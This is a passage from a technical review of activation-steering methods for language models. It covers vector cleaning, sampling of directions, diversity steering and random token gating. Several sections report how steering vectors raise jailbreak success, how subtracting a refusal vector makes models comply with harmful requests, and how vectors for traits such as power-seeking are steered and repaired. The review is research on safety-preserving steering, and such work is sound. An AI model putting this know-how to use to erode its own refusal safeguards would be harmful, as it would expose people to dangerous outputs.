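One failure in *Genesis Steering* shows how large a shared error can be. On Llama, a vector built from 128 refusals and 128 helpful replies selected by one membership score reached a steerability of only 0.489, compared with 0.943 for random draws of the same size. Outputs degenerated on 41 percent of prompts, compared with 4 percent for the random draws. The selected refusals and helpful replies came largely from different datasets. One dataset supplied 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the helpful replies, and another supplied 29 and 74.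 Subtracting the two averages therefore captured the difference between datasets as well as the difference between refusing and helping. Adding more examples chosen in the same way would not have fixed this.

The position where a researcher records the activation can have a similar effect, because it is the same for every example. Bodin and colleagues built two vectors from multiple-choice refusal questions with answers written by researchers. When they recorded activations at the answer letter, steerability on Tülu was 0.168, slightly below the 0.182 of a random direction. Averaging activations over the words of the answer raised it to 0.459, still far below the result for any of the seven safety datasets. Both vectors used the same questions and written answers, so the recording position explains much of the gap between them. The remaining gap to the safety datasets may come partly from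 the written answers, which differed in style from the models' own replies.

Shared errors can also weaken a model's safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* measured how ordinary averaged vectors for traits such as openness, hallucination and self-awareness changed the success rate of jailbreaks in six models. Depending on the trait and the model, the rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The paper also compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, computed as the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15.

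Within the Qwen family, the same overlap had a larger effect in larger models. The trait's meaning poorly predicted the effect. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made jailbreaks less successful. Averaging over thousands of self-awareness questions would not remove the vector's overlap with refusal, because the overlap is part of the mean difference and doesn't come from a few unlucky examples.

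Averaging over several sources does not remove such errors when all the sources share them, so several groups have tried to subtract them directly. Their methods all produce one fixed vector but define errors differently.

### Removing high-curvature components

Azizi and colleagues use their curvature measurements to decide which components of a steering vector to remove. They remove those along the most strongly curved directions, which they call sharp, because small changes in these directions have large and erratic effects on behaviour.

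They begin with a difference-in-means vector from 20 contrast pairs. They estimate the curvature around it from 12 other prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card. They keep the 15 directions with the strongest curvature, e₁ to e₁₅, and subtract the vector's components along them:

v_clean = v − Σₖ (eₖ·v) eₖ

In their experiments, the sharp directions contained at most about 5 percent of the vector's squared length. Removing a share ε of the squared length leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − ε). The cleaned vector therefore had nearly the same direction and length as the original, with a cosine above 0.974 and more than 97 percent of the length.

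The reduction in curvature is less certain. The paper compares the strongest curvature in any direction with the strongest that remains after the 15 sharp directions are removed, and gives a median ratio of 4, with a range of 1.7 to 12.3, over 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. This ratio doesn't measure the reduction for a real steering vector, whose curvature starts well below the maximum. If the ratio is 4 and the sharp directions hold 5 percent of the vector's squared length, the vector's curvature is at most 0.05 + 0.95/4 = 0.29 of the maximum before cleaning and at most 0.25 after. The actual reduction could be much larger than these limits suggest if the rest of the vector lies mainly in flat directions.

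The effects on generated text are more informative. Azizi and colleagues compared cleaned and original vectors in 25 settings covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The cleaned vector scored better in all 25, with 50 replies per setting. At one layer of Mistral, cleaning raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. On Qwen, the unsteered model refused 78 percent of harmful requests. The original vector should have increased refusals but reduced them to 36–44 percent, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised them to 88–98 percent.

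However, a vector that lowers refusals when it should raise them is a poor baseline. The original vectors had the wrong sign on at least one model for three of the four behaviours tested. Reversing the sign was not enough to match cleaning. On the refusal settings with inverted vectors, the cleaned vector still beat the reversed one by 23 to 38 percentage points. But these generation tests used a fixed strength for each behaviour instead of tuning it for each vector. In another comparison on Qwen, cleaning made a much smaller difference, raising refusals from 92 to 100 percent. A standard refusal direction, computed with a different method from earlier work, reached 100 percent without cleaning. Cleaning may therefore add little to a well-chosen ordinary vector.

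Cleaning did reduce some kinds of damage. On Llama, it cut the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. On harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, the original vector raised Qwen's false refusals from 4 to 16 percent, while the cleaned vector raised them to 11 percent. At twice that strength, Qwen refused 53 percent of these questions outright with the original vector and 6 percent with the cleaned one, although most of its replies with the cleaned vector were only partly helpful.

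A smaller KL divergence at the same α could mean that the cleaned vector steers less. To rule this out, the researchers would have to lower the original vector's strength until the two divergences matched. Weaker steering is unlikely to explain everything, because the cleaned vector often had a larger intended effect. When the researchers subtracted the vectors to make the models comply with harmful requests, the cleaned one also produced more full or partial compliance than the original, 80 against 68 percent on Qwen and 40 against 33 percent on Llama. Removing the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, instead of the sharp ones, made steering worse in the one setting they tested. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which directions the researchers remove.

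### Projecting onto a contrastive subspace

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) defines the unwanted part by comparing the target concept with others. If examples of anger, fear and surprise vary along a direction as much as examples of joy do, that direction probably reflects topic, length or writing style and has little to do with joy.

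The method needs labelled examples of several concepts. It computes the mean activation μₜ for each concept t, then the mean of those means, μ_G. The raw steering vector for a target concept t is δₜ = μₜ − μ_G, so μ_G replaces the usual single set of negative examples as the baseline.

The next step measures how the examples of each concept are scattered around μ_G. For concept c, the scatter matrix S_c is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its activations. The method then forms

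Aₜ = Sₜ − r × (average S_c over the other concepts)

where r controls how heavily it penalises variation found in the other concepts. The leading k eigenvectors of Aₜ are the directions in which the target's activations extend far from the centre while those of the other concepts stay close to it. Projecting δₜ onto these k directions gives the steering vector. The calculation needs no gradient training, and at run time the model still receives a single added vector at one layer.

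The most direct test of whether this removes what averaging leaves is to plant an error in the training data. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering open-ended text, and built two training sets of equal size for each. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2 and combine concept expression, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The skewed topics reduced the unprojected vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector scored 0.543 with the same skewed data, 12 percent below its score with the natural mix. Deleting the planted topic direction by hand, which requires knowing what it is, gave 0.583.

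With skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.85 before projection and 0.07 after, which is consistent with the scores. Because the two training sets were the same size, the loss came from the shared topic, not from a shortage of examples.

The main comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four benchmarks: AxBench, personality, emotion and truthfulness. The researchers tuned every method over the same range of strengths. On all but the truthfulness benchmark, they reported the strongest effect each method reached while fluency and relevance stayed above 85 percent. This is fairer than comparing vectors at one fixed α, because a method can't look better by damaging the text more or by steering less.

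The projected vector beat all six other activation methods in each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, it scored 75 to 151 percent higher than an ordinary difference-in-means vector. Other margins were small. On the personality benchmark with Llama, it scored 83.1 out of 100, compared with 82.9 for a method that transforms activations at several layers. Written prompts did better on AxBench, scoring about 1.0, while the projected vector's highest score was below 0.9. On the other three benchmarks, the projected vector beat the prompts on all three models.

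The method has two settings, k and r, that an ordinary vector lacks, and the researchers tuned them separately for each concept. This extra tuning explains only some of the advantage. On AxBench with Gemma, the ordinary vector scored 0.48, while the projected vector scored 0.70 with one pair of settings shared across concepts and 0.84 with settings tuned for each concept. With the shared settings, the method beat every other activation method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Applying projection to an ordinary difference-in-means vector also added 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the new centre.

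This also requires data from other concepts, though not much. Most of the benefit came from adding 5 to 10 other concepts, performance peaked at about 20, and 50 did slightly worse.

In a test of 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93 to 80 percent with the projected vector and from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt. With an ordinary vector, it fell from 36 to 10 percent, largely because the model began to repeat itself. Small errors in a vector may matter more in long conversations, since every steered reply becomes part of the context for the next. The test used only five concepts, and the researchers chose all the vectors' settings based on the opening turn.

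### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pass the positive and negative examples through an SAE, average each feature's activation within each set, and rank the features by how much the two averages differ. They keep the top k features, set the rest to zero and reconstruct the activations. They then compute the steering vector from the reconstructed activations in the usual way.

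This procedure removes a different kind of error by discarding features whose average activation differs little between the two sets. These features are mostly small contributions and leftover sampling noise. A shared error with a large effect, such as a topic found mainly among the positive examples, would produce a large difference and stay in the vector. The method also adds back the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any error in that part returns to the vector.

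The gains were correspondingly small. Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each, and scored each vector by how much it increased the share of replies showing the behaviour. Cleaning with the best of four values of k raised the scores of five of the six difference-in-means vectors by 4 to 10 percentage points and lowered the refusal vector's score by 2 points.

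With 50 prompts, a single reply changes the success rate by two percentage points, and choosing the best of four results favours the cleaned vector even if cleaning has no effect. When k is the same for all behaviours, the average change ranges from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.7, starting from an average success rate of about 20 percent. In a separate experiment, adding discarded features back in larger amounts generally reduced success, so those features can do harm when amplified, but this does not show that they do much harm at their natural size. The study mainly measured success rate, so it provides little evidence on whether cleaning protects fluency or capability.

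### Removing a safety-degrading direction

A researcher who knows which kind of damage to prevent can search for the direction responsible. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that subtracting the model's refusal direction from the steering vector often helped very little, even though that direction had predicted changes in jailbreak success well. Earlier research had shown that several independent directions control refusal, so a given steering vector may disturb a direction other than the standard one.

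They therefore learn a direction r̂ for the steering vector they want to repair, and subtract the vector's component along it.

Training adjusts r̂ to make the steered model more likely to begin its replies to harmful prompts with words typical of refusals, subject to two constraints. The output probabilities must stay close to those under the original vector on prompts that call for the steered behaviour, and these words must not become more likely on harmless prompts than they are in the unsteered model. The training procedure gives more weight to whichever constraint r̂ currently violates.

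The researchers used vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness because these behaviours were the easiest to steer. The harmful training prompts were either unmodified or used one of three jailbreak templates, and the tests added three automated attacks that were absent from training. The table gives the mean and worst-case percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B: mean / worst | Qwen2.5-14B: mean / worst | Llama-3.1-8B: mean / worst |
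|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the learned direction cancelled nearly all of the added risk on Llama and more than all of it on the two Qwen models, leaving them safer than with no steering. The extra safety arises because the training objective keeps rewarding refusals after they have returned to the unsteered level. It is still an off-target effect, though usually a welcome one, and the constraint on harmless prompts is meant to keep the model from becoming overcautious.

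Li and Kasneci report that the corrected vectors preserved the original steering effect with little change in false refusals. The method is designed only to match the original vector's control, so it would not repair a vector that steers many prompts the wrong way. It also needs new training for each steering vector and examples of the damage to be prevented. The contrastive subspace needs no such examples, but there is no particular reason to expect it to remove a vector's overlap with refusal unless that overlap also appears in the other concepts.

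### Cleaned vectors as rivals to ensembles

None of these four papers compares a cleaned vector with an ensemble. Xenos and colleagues used the widest range of activation baselines, but none was an average of separately built vectors or a vector drawn at random from a set. The evidence for the two approaches therefore comes from different behaviours and measures.

On that evidence, a cleaned vector seems to be the stronger alternative when the main problem is an error shared by all the available data. In *Genesis Steering*, pooling seven datasets worked better than using the average dataset but not better than using the best one, whereas contrastive projection roughly doubled an ordinary vector's AxBench score at a controlled level of text quality. The comparison is loose because refusal vectors already scored close to the maximum. Support for the other methods is weaker or narrower. Removing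 sharp directions gave its largest gains over badly inverted vectors, SAE denoising had small and inconsistent effects, and the learned correction addresses only safety.

A researcher could average vectors from several sources to reduce the errors particular to each, then project out the errors they share. Projecting out a fixed set of directions is a linear operation, so doing it once on the average gives the same result as doing it on each vector before averaging. The result would still be one fixed vector, with no extra computation when the model runs.

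The order matters more for sampling because the vectors remain separate. If they differ along sharp directions, where the model is most sensitive, each draw disturbs the model differently along those directions. Removing those directions from every vector in the set should reduce the harm from sampling while keeping most of the variety.

A direct test would compare three methods using the same examples from several sources. The first would average the sources' vectors, the second would build a single vector from the pooled examples and clean it, and the third would do both. The researcher would tune the strength of each and compare their effects on behaviour at equal fluency and safety. If the single vector were not cleaned, an ensemble could perform better merely because the single vector contained an error that simple linear algebra would have removed.

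## Choosing among several directions: at random, per run or by input

Averaging and cleaning both produce one fixed vector. A researcher can instead keep several directions and choose among them each time the model runs, either at random or by a rule. To first order, drawing directions at random has the same average effect as using their mean, so keeping them separate needs another benefit to justify it. It might make outputs usefully varied or let the researcher match the direction to the prompt.

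### Drawing a direction from a Gaussian

The idea of sampling steering directions from a distribution goes back to *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper was motivated by the concern that a probe's weights change with the examples used to train it, so any single vector depends partly on chance. It instead represents a concept as a Gaussian distribution of directions around a mean, called the Gaussian concept subspace (GCS).

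For each of 16 concepts, such as birds or tennis tournaments, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that did not. The researchers drew 1,000 of each with replacement, fitted a logistic regression probe to the last-token activations, and kept its normalised weights as one vector. They repeated this 1,000 times per concept and computed the mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² of each coordinate j across the vectors. To generate a new direction, they drew each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, mostly using draws within one standard deviation (1σ) of the mean.

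Treating the coordinates as independent makes the estimate feasible, because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has over 8 million distinct entries, far more than 1,000 vectors can determine. But it discards information about which coordinates vary together. If the fitted probes differ mainly along a few directions, the generated ones will vary along many more. Azizi and colleagues found that models are far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the generated probes could have quite different side effects from the fitted ones.

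A more basic problem with reading the cloud as a map of the concept is that its spread measures sampling error. All 1,000 probes for a concept come from the same pool of GPT-4o descriptions and differ only in which descriptions each one included, so the spread would shrink if each probe had more examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a concept may have many facets and therefore occupy several dimensions, but the spread would not reveal a facet that the whole pool lacked, or an error that the whole pool shared.

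Generated vectors drawn within 1σ resembled one another more than the fitted ones did, with cosine similarities above 0.93 compared with about 0.8 to 0.9. They are more consistent because the 1σ limit keeps them close to the mean. If the limit applies to each coordinate, it leaves only 29 percent of the variance. With a typical similarity of 0.85 between fitted vectors, that implies 0.95 between generated vectors and 0.90 between a generated and a fitted one. The paper reports 0.88 to 0.93 for the latter.

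The generated vectors also classified descriptions about as accurately as the fitted vectors, and sometimes better. Accuracy was generally highest near the mean. The comparison slightly favours the generated vectors, because the researchers tested each fitted vector on the 8,000 descriptions left out of its training sample but tested the generated vectors on all 10,000, which had together determined the mean.

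### What the steering test compared

In the steering experiment, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for angry film reviews of up to ten words and tried to make them joyful. They mixed the concept vector v into the last token's activation h at every layer except the first and last, replacing h with (1 − a)h + av. They rescaled v to match the range of h, so differences in raw vector length should not have affected the comparison. GPT-4o gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for joyfulness and one for how repetitive or chaotic it was.

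For each limit from 1σ to 5σ, they averaged the sampled vectors and steered with the average rather than with individual draws. The table gives each method's highest joyfulness score over nine strengths, and how disordered the text was at the strength that produced it.

| Vector | Highest joyfulness | Disorder at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Average of draws within 1σ | 2.98 | 4.86 |
| Average of draws within 2σ | 2.63 | 5.85 |
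| Average of draws within 3σ | 2.57 | 5.63 |
| Average of draws within 4σ | 2.72 | 6.80 |
| Average of draws within 5σ | 2.46 | 4.77 |
| One probe trained on all the examples | 3.02 | 5.92 |
| Difference in means | 1.80 | 5.44 |

The best averaged vector matched the single probe on joyfulness and produced less disordered text at its peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but the difference could be noise. Averaging many draws from a symmetrical distribution recovers the mean. If each limit used 1,000 draws, as in the rest of the paper, and the similarities were like those above, the 1σ and 5σ averages should point within about a degree of each other. The first five rows are therefore tests of almost the same vector, and the differences between them give a rough idea of the noise. Highest joyfulness varies by half a point and disorder by two points, more than the apparent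 advantage over the single probe. Each score also seems to be an average of only about 50 reviews.

Results across all nine strengths suggest the same thing. The single probe averaged 2.01 for joyfulness and 5.22 for disorder, compared with 1.76 and 4.82 for the 1σ average. Both the effect and the damage were somewhat larger, as they would be if the same vector were applied slightly more strongly.

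In this experiment, the mean of many probes steered about as well as one probe trained on all the data. Both did much better than a difference-in-means vector, which suggests that the method of finding the direction mattered more than repeating it 1,000 times. The experiment does not show that sampled vectors beat their mean, because it effectively tested the mean.

### A single tuned probe as the rival

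Adjusting a probe's regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights, can also make the probe less noisy when training data is limited. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach directly with GCS. It fits one logistic regression per layer with a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. It tries 100 values of λ, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation data, and refits the probe on the training and validation data together.

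The penalty matters because activations have so many dimensions that a flat boundary can often separate the training examples perfectly. Gao and colleagues found perfect separation in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. When this happens, a regression without a penalty can keep lowering its loss by making the weights larger, and the direction may depend heavily on quirks of the sample.

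Their theoretical analysis relates this to averaging. Suppose the learned vector has a component of length a along the true direction and perpendicular noise of length s. Its cosine with the true direction is a/√(a² + s²), and the cosine between two probes with independent noise is a²/(a² + s²). Averaging cancels noise across probes, while a well-chosen λ increases the ratio of a to s within one probe. Both reduce much the same error, so using one leaves less for the other to remove.

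Gao and colleagues tested both methods on six models and six datasets. At the layer chosen on validation data, average accuracy was 86.6 percent for the tuned probe, 84.9 percent for GCS and 83.6 percent for a single probe with a preset penalty. The tuned probe beat GCS in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. GCS therefore seems to improve on an untuned probe but not on a tuned one, though part of the tuned probe's lead may come from refitting on the validation data, which GCS did not do.

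Averaging did produce a steadier direction. When the researchers repeatedly deleted a random fifth of the training data, the median similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.95 for GCS, 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the preset one. Difference-in-means vectors were steadier still, at 0.99, but had the lowest accuracy, 82.7 percent.

For steering, they set the strength separately for each activation. Let g(h) be the probe's logit, the score that it converts into a probability that the concept is present, and let g₀ be the logit of the target probability. To push towards the concept, the rule uses the smallest sufficient strength,

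α(h) = max(0, (g₀ − g(h)) / ‖w‖)

This adds nothing when the probe already gives the target probability. The researchers used it to steer film reviews written in response to 100 neutral prompts, with three random seeds per prompt. A language model that was not told which method produced each review scored each quality from 1 to 10. The scores below cover the 160 of 300 cases in which every condition gave a valid output.

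| Method | Strength of target sentiment | Text quality | Naturalness | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.74 | – | – | 5.61 |
| GCS | 2.14 | 7.88 | 7.89 | 5.76 |
| Tuned probe | 2.88 | 7.91 | 7.93 | 6.05 |

The tuned probe moved sentiment nearly three times as far as GCS without a visible loss of quality. This is fairly good evidence against the need for a thousand probes, but the two methods were not matched for the size of the displacement. The rule shifts the activation until each probe assigns it the same target probability, and the displacement this takes depends on ‖w‖. Starting from an activation the probe scores at 0.5, a probe with weights half as large needs twice the displacement. Since the penalty also controls the size of the weights, tuning λ can change the size of the displacement as well as its direction. GCS might have matched the tuned probe at a higher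 strength, particularly since its text quality was good enough to allow an increase.

The paper's other steering results show why a probe's own score is a poor way to make interventions comparable. The formula ensures that the rule reaches its target probability, and it did so in every case tested. Yet in one example, steering towards hate speech produced a sentence praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society. Some layers also needed strengths as high as 249, although the median for each task was between about 4 and 12.

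### Sampling to cover a whole concept

Sampling has a clearer purpose when the concept contains many things. A vector for "animals" might make a model mention lions every time, when a user may want frogs and owls as well. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. Here the spread of directions is meant to capture real differences, such as those between lions and frogs, which would remain however much data the researcher collected.

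Most of the methods they tested represent the concept as an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin. Each point in it has the form

s = Lz + b

The offset b is the average activation on examples of the concept. The k columns of L are directions along which those examples vary, and z contains k random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Appapogu and colleagues replaced the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs. To protect fluency, they reduced α as the text went on.

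The choice of σ needs care because the typical length of Lz is σ√k. With 16 directions and σ equal to a quarter of the length of the offset b, the random part is already as long as b. The subspace is unbounded, so a large enough σ would produce points unlike any activation the model normally has. Appapogu and colleagues therefore chose σ empirically to keep the samples within the typical range of the model's activations, and tuned α by grid search.

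They drew 30 points for each of five test prompts. A judge model scored concept expression, fluency and adherence to the original instruction from 0 to 2. The researchers added a diversity score, also from 0 to 2, based on how evenly the outputs covered individual examples and broader categories such as mammals and reptiles. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so a method can't score well if its outputs are otherwise perfect but all name the same animal, or if they name many animals in broken sentences. These results are for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the six concepts.

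| Method | Concept | Fluency | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Single difference-in-means direction, no offset | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random directions around the average activation | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Difference-in-means subspace around the average activation | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

The subspace easily beat the single direction, but much of the gap comes from the offset b. Removing b from the subspace methods lowered their scores on all four models. Adding directions made little difference on Gemma-3-1B, where scores were fairly stable between one direction and sixteen as long as the samples were centred on b. On that model, random directions around b gave as much diversity as the fitted subspace and scored lower mainly on concept expression. Random directions did much worse on the other three models,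 so the fitted directions contribute something there.

The single direction was also at a disadvantage. Without an offset, the sampling rule multiplies it by a random number centred on zero, so half the draws point away from the concept and many are close to zero. This is very different from adding a steering vector at a tuned strength. Appapogu and colleagues note that ordinary addition is often effective, but report that it made outputs collapse onto a few examples in their tests. The benchmark therefore supports using subspaces to get variety, but is much weaker evidence on whether they express a concept more reliably than a well-tuned vector.

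Using b itself every time, with no sampling, would be a useful baseline, but none of the listed methods or baselines does this. It would probably express the concept about as well as sampling around b, since the two have the same average effect to first order. The difference in diversity would show how much the sampling adds.

On Gemma-3-1B, outputs from the difference-in-means subspace mentioned an average of 72 animals absent from the training data, compared with 41 for the single direction. Days of the week have a natural order, so they can also be steered along a curve through the seven days' average activations. On Gemma-3-27B, this curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.76 to 1.84 for the flat subspaces and 1.87 for a written prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, below both. Across the six concepts, prompting beat every steering method on the larger models, so a user who only wants varied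 animals may not need steering.

### A different direction for each parallel run

Variety is worth more when several attempts count as one. A researcher can have a model attempt a mathematics problem N times and check whether any answer is correct, a measure called Pass@N. If the attempts are independent and run i succeeds with probability qᵢ, then

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N)

If eight attempts are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of success, Pass@8 is 94 percent. If all eight repeat the same reasoning, it is 30 percent. Making failures less alike can therefore raise Pass@8 a great deal without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

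Unequal success rates across runs can also raise Pass@2. Two runs that each succeed 30 percent of the time have a Pass@2 of 51 percent. If steering raises one run's success rate to 60 percent and lowers the other's to zero, the average is unchanged but Pass@2 rises to 60 percent. Someone who reads only one output would not benefit on average. The gain also requires a way to recognise the correct answer, because a majority vote could choose a wrong answer that several runs share even when another run has found the right one.

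*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPREAD, a method that chooses directions by optimisation instead of at random. The model writes N solutions in parallel. After 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens, SPREAD pauses generation and computes a separate vector for each run from the runs' latest activations. It then adds each vector to its run at every token until the next pause. It needs no examples of good reasoning, because it uses only the current activations.

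If the columns of H are the N activations and the columns of V are the N steering vectors, SPREAD chooses V to maximise

det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V))

For two steered activations x and y at an angle θ, this equals 1 + ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + ‖x‖²‖y‖² sin²θ. The last term is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, so the objective grows as the two runs point in more different directions. For more runs, it adds up the squared volumes for every subset, which stops the method from pushing one run far away while leaving the rest bunched together. Each steering vector has a fixed length, so the search takes place on a set of spheres. "Riemannian" refers to optimising on such curved surfaces. The search starts by pointing each vector away from the average of the runs.

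Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this set has no shared behaviour to promote. Its whole purpose lies in the differences that averaging would remove.

Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues compared SPREAD with ordinary sampling on three sets of problems, using a general and a mathematics-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested five temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. With the shorter of two vector lengths, Pass@N rose in 21 of the 30 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. The average gain was 4.3 percentage points on AIME24, which has only 30 problems, but 0.6 points on MATH500 (500 problems) and 0.4 on OlympiadBench (675 problems). Each result comes from a single random seed.

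The larger gain on AIME24 is hard to interpret. A judge model also counted the distinct approaches among the solutions to each problem. For ordinary sampling with the general model, this count fell from 6.67 at temperature 1.0 to 3.37 at 0.6, then rose to 6.17 at 0.4. Variety normally declines as temperature falls, so the rise may reflect an inconsistency in how the researchers generated or scored the baseline. Six of the ten AIME24 baselines have counts below 4. SPREAD's average gain was 6.1 points in those six settings and 1.7 in the other four.

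On the two larger sets, SPREAD barely increased variety. The number of distinct approaches under SPREAD and ordinary sampling never differed by more than 0.12. When the squared length of the vectors was ten times larger, this difference changed little, and the average gain on OlympiadBench disappeared.

The interventions may have been too weak. SPREAD sets ‖vᵢ‖² = C‖hᵢ‖/1,536, with C equal to 1 or 10. For an activation of length 100, the steering vector has length 0.26 when C is 1 and 0.81 when C is 10, less than 1 percent of the activation's length. SPREAD adds the vector at the final layer, so no later layer processes the change, and it can redirect a solution only by changing which word is chosen next. A stronger vector at an earlier layer might produce more varied reasoning, though it could also make each attempt worse.

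The main comparison also lacks a baseline of random vectors of the same length, one per run. That baseline would show whether the optimisation helps or whether any small disturbance would work as well. A single vector shared by all the runs would instead test whether improving every attempt is better than making the attempts differ.

### Matching the direction to the input

The best direction may depend on the prompt. A researcher could sort the training prompts into clusters, compute a vector for each cluster, and steer each new prompt with the vector of the most similar cluster. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues cite similar earlier work that uses separate vectors for different types of hallucination.

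Suppose there are k equally common types of prompt. Each type responds to its own vector with an effect of 1 and to any other type's vector with an effect of c, where c is also the cosine similarity between the vectors. If the matching is correct with probability r, the average effect is

r + (1 − r)c

Choosing at random makes r equal to 1/k, which gives the same average effect as the unscaled mean vector. When c is below 1, any matching better than chance therefore beats random sampling. The mean vector rescaled to full length is harder to beat, since its effect on every type is √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k).

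| Similarity c between five vectors | Random choice | Rescaled mean | Matching, 80 percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

When the vectors are similar, even perfect matching can add only about 9 percent to the effect of the mean. Matching becomes much more useful as the vectors diverge, especially when a vector that helps one type of prompt pushes another the wrong way, because averaging then cancels most of the effect. With c = 0.3, matching has to be correct more than 52 percent of the time to beat the rescaled mean.

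The two methods also differ in risk, which the average effect does not show. The mean gives every prompt a moderate effect, while matching gives most prompts the full effect but applies the wrong vector at full strength to the rest. If c is negative, those prompts move away from the intended behaviour. A researcher using matching would need to report how often this happens as well as the average effect.

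Cluster-based selection can work much worse on one model than on others. One method in MAXBENCH divides a model's activations on general text into 9,000 clusters and selects the one most associated with the concept, choosing once per concept instead of once per prompt. For days of the week, it scored between 1.34 and 1.55 on three models but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where subspaces built directly from examples scored at least 1.75. A poorly chosen cluster would explain the low score, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

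Varying the strength is a simpler way to adapt to the input. The rule Gao and colleagues used keeps one direction per layer and steers only as far as the probe's target requires. Across their tasks, it intervened on 54 to 83 percent of layer-prompt pairs. A matching method may gain some of its advantage by steering less where the model already shows the behaviour. It should therefore be compared with a single vector whose strength also adapts to the prompt. If the baseline's strength were fixed, benefits from adjusting the strength would be attributed to the choice of direction.

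## Steering a random subset of tokens

Random gating applies a single direction to randomly chosen tokens. The main evidence comes from *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi and colleagues, July 2026), which measures how much of a steering vector's effect remains when it acts on only some tokens. On the smaller of the two models tested, steering half the tokens kept most of the reduction in toxicity but less than half of the increase in fear. Comparing the two behaviours helps show how much of the remaining effect a weaker vector could have achieved.

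### One gate per token or one per text

Stochastic token steering is ordinary random gating, with a separate draw at every position. Stochastic block steering draws a single gate for the whole text. If the gate opens, the method steers each of the first 32 or 64 tokens and none after them; otherwise, it doesn't steer the text at all. The block version builds on earlier evidence that the first few tokens have an outsized influence on the rest of a reply.

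To find the direction, the researchers ran an SAE on 300 texts that showed the behaviour and 300 that did not. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on the first set, added up the directions of the top ten, and scaled the sum to length 1. The vector is therefore already a small ensemble. If the ten directions were equally long and at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of 0.32 with the sum. The experiments vary where they apply this vector, so they do not test whether ten features steer better than one.

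Eshraghi and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, each at one middle layer. In the toxicity task, the models continued highly toxic prompts while the vector pushed towards less toxic text. In the emotion tasks, they continued the first half of a neutral sentence while the vector pushed towards fear or sadness. Classifiers scored the continuations, and the effect of steering is the difference in score between the steered and unsteered models.

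In all the main experiments, the researchers protected fluency by restoring each activation's length, keeping its projection on v between 0 and 40, and penalising repeated words. In a test on Gemma, these safeguards together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition by about two thirds.

The lower limit on the projection also changes the effective steering strength. For example, a token may have a projection of 10 on the toxicity direction when the method subtracts 35, the strength used for Gemma. The limit stops the projection at zero, so it falls by only 10. Subtracting 17.5 would also take it to zero, so the two strengths would have nearly the same effect on that token.

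### How the effect changes with the share of steered tokens

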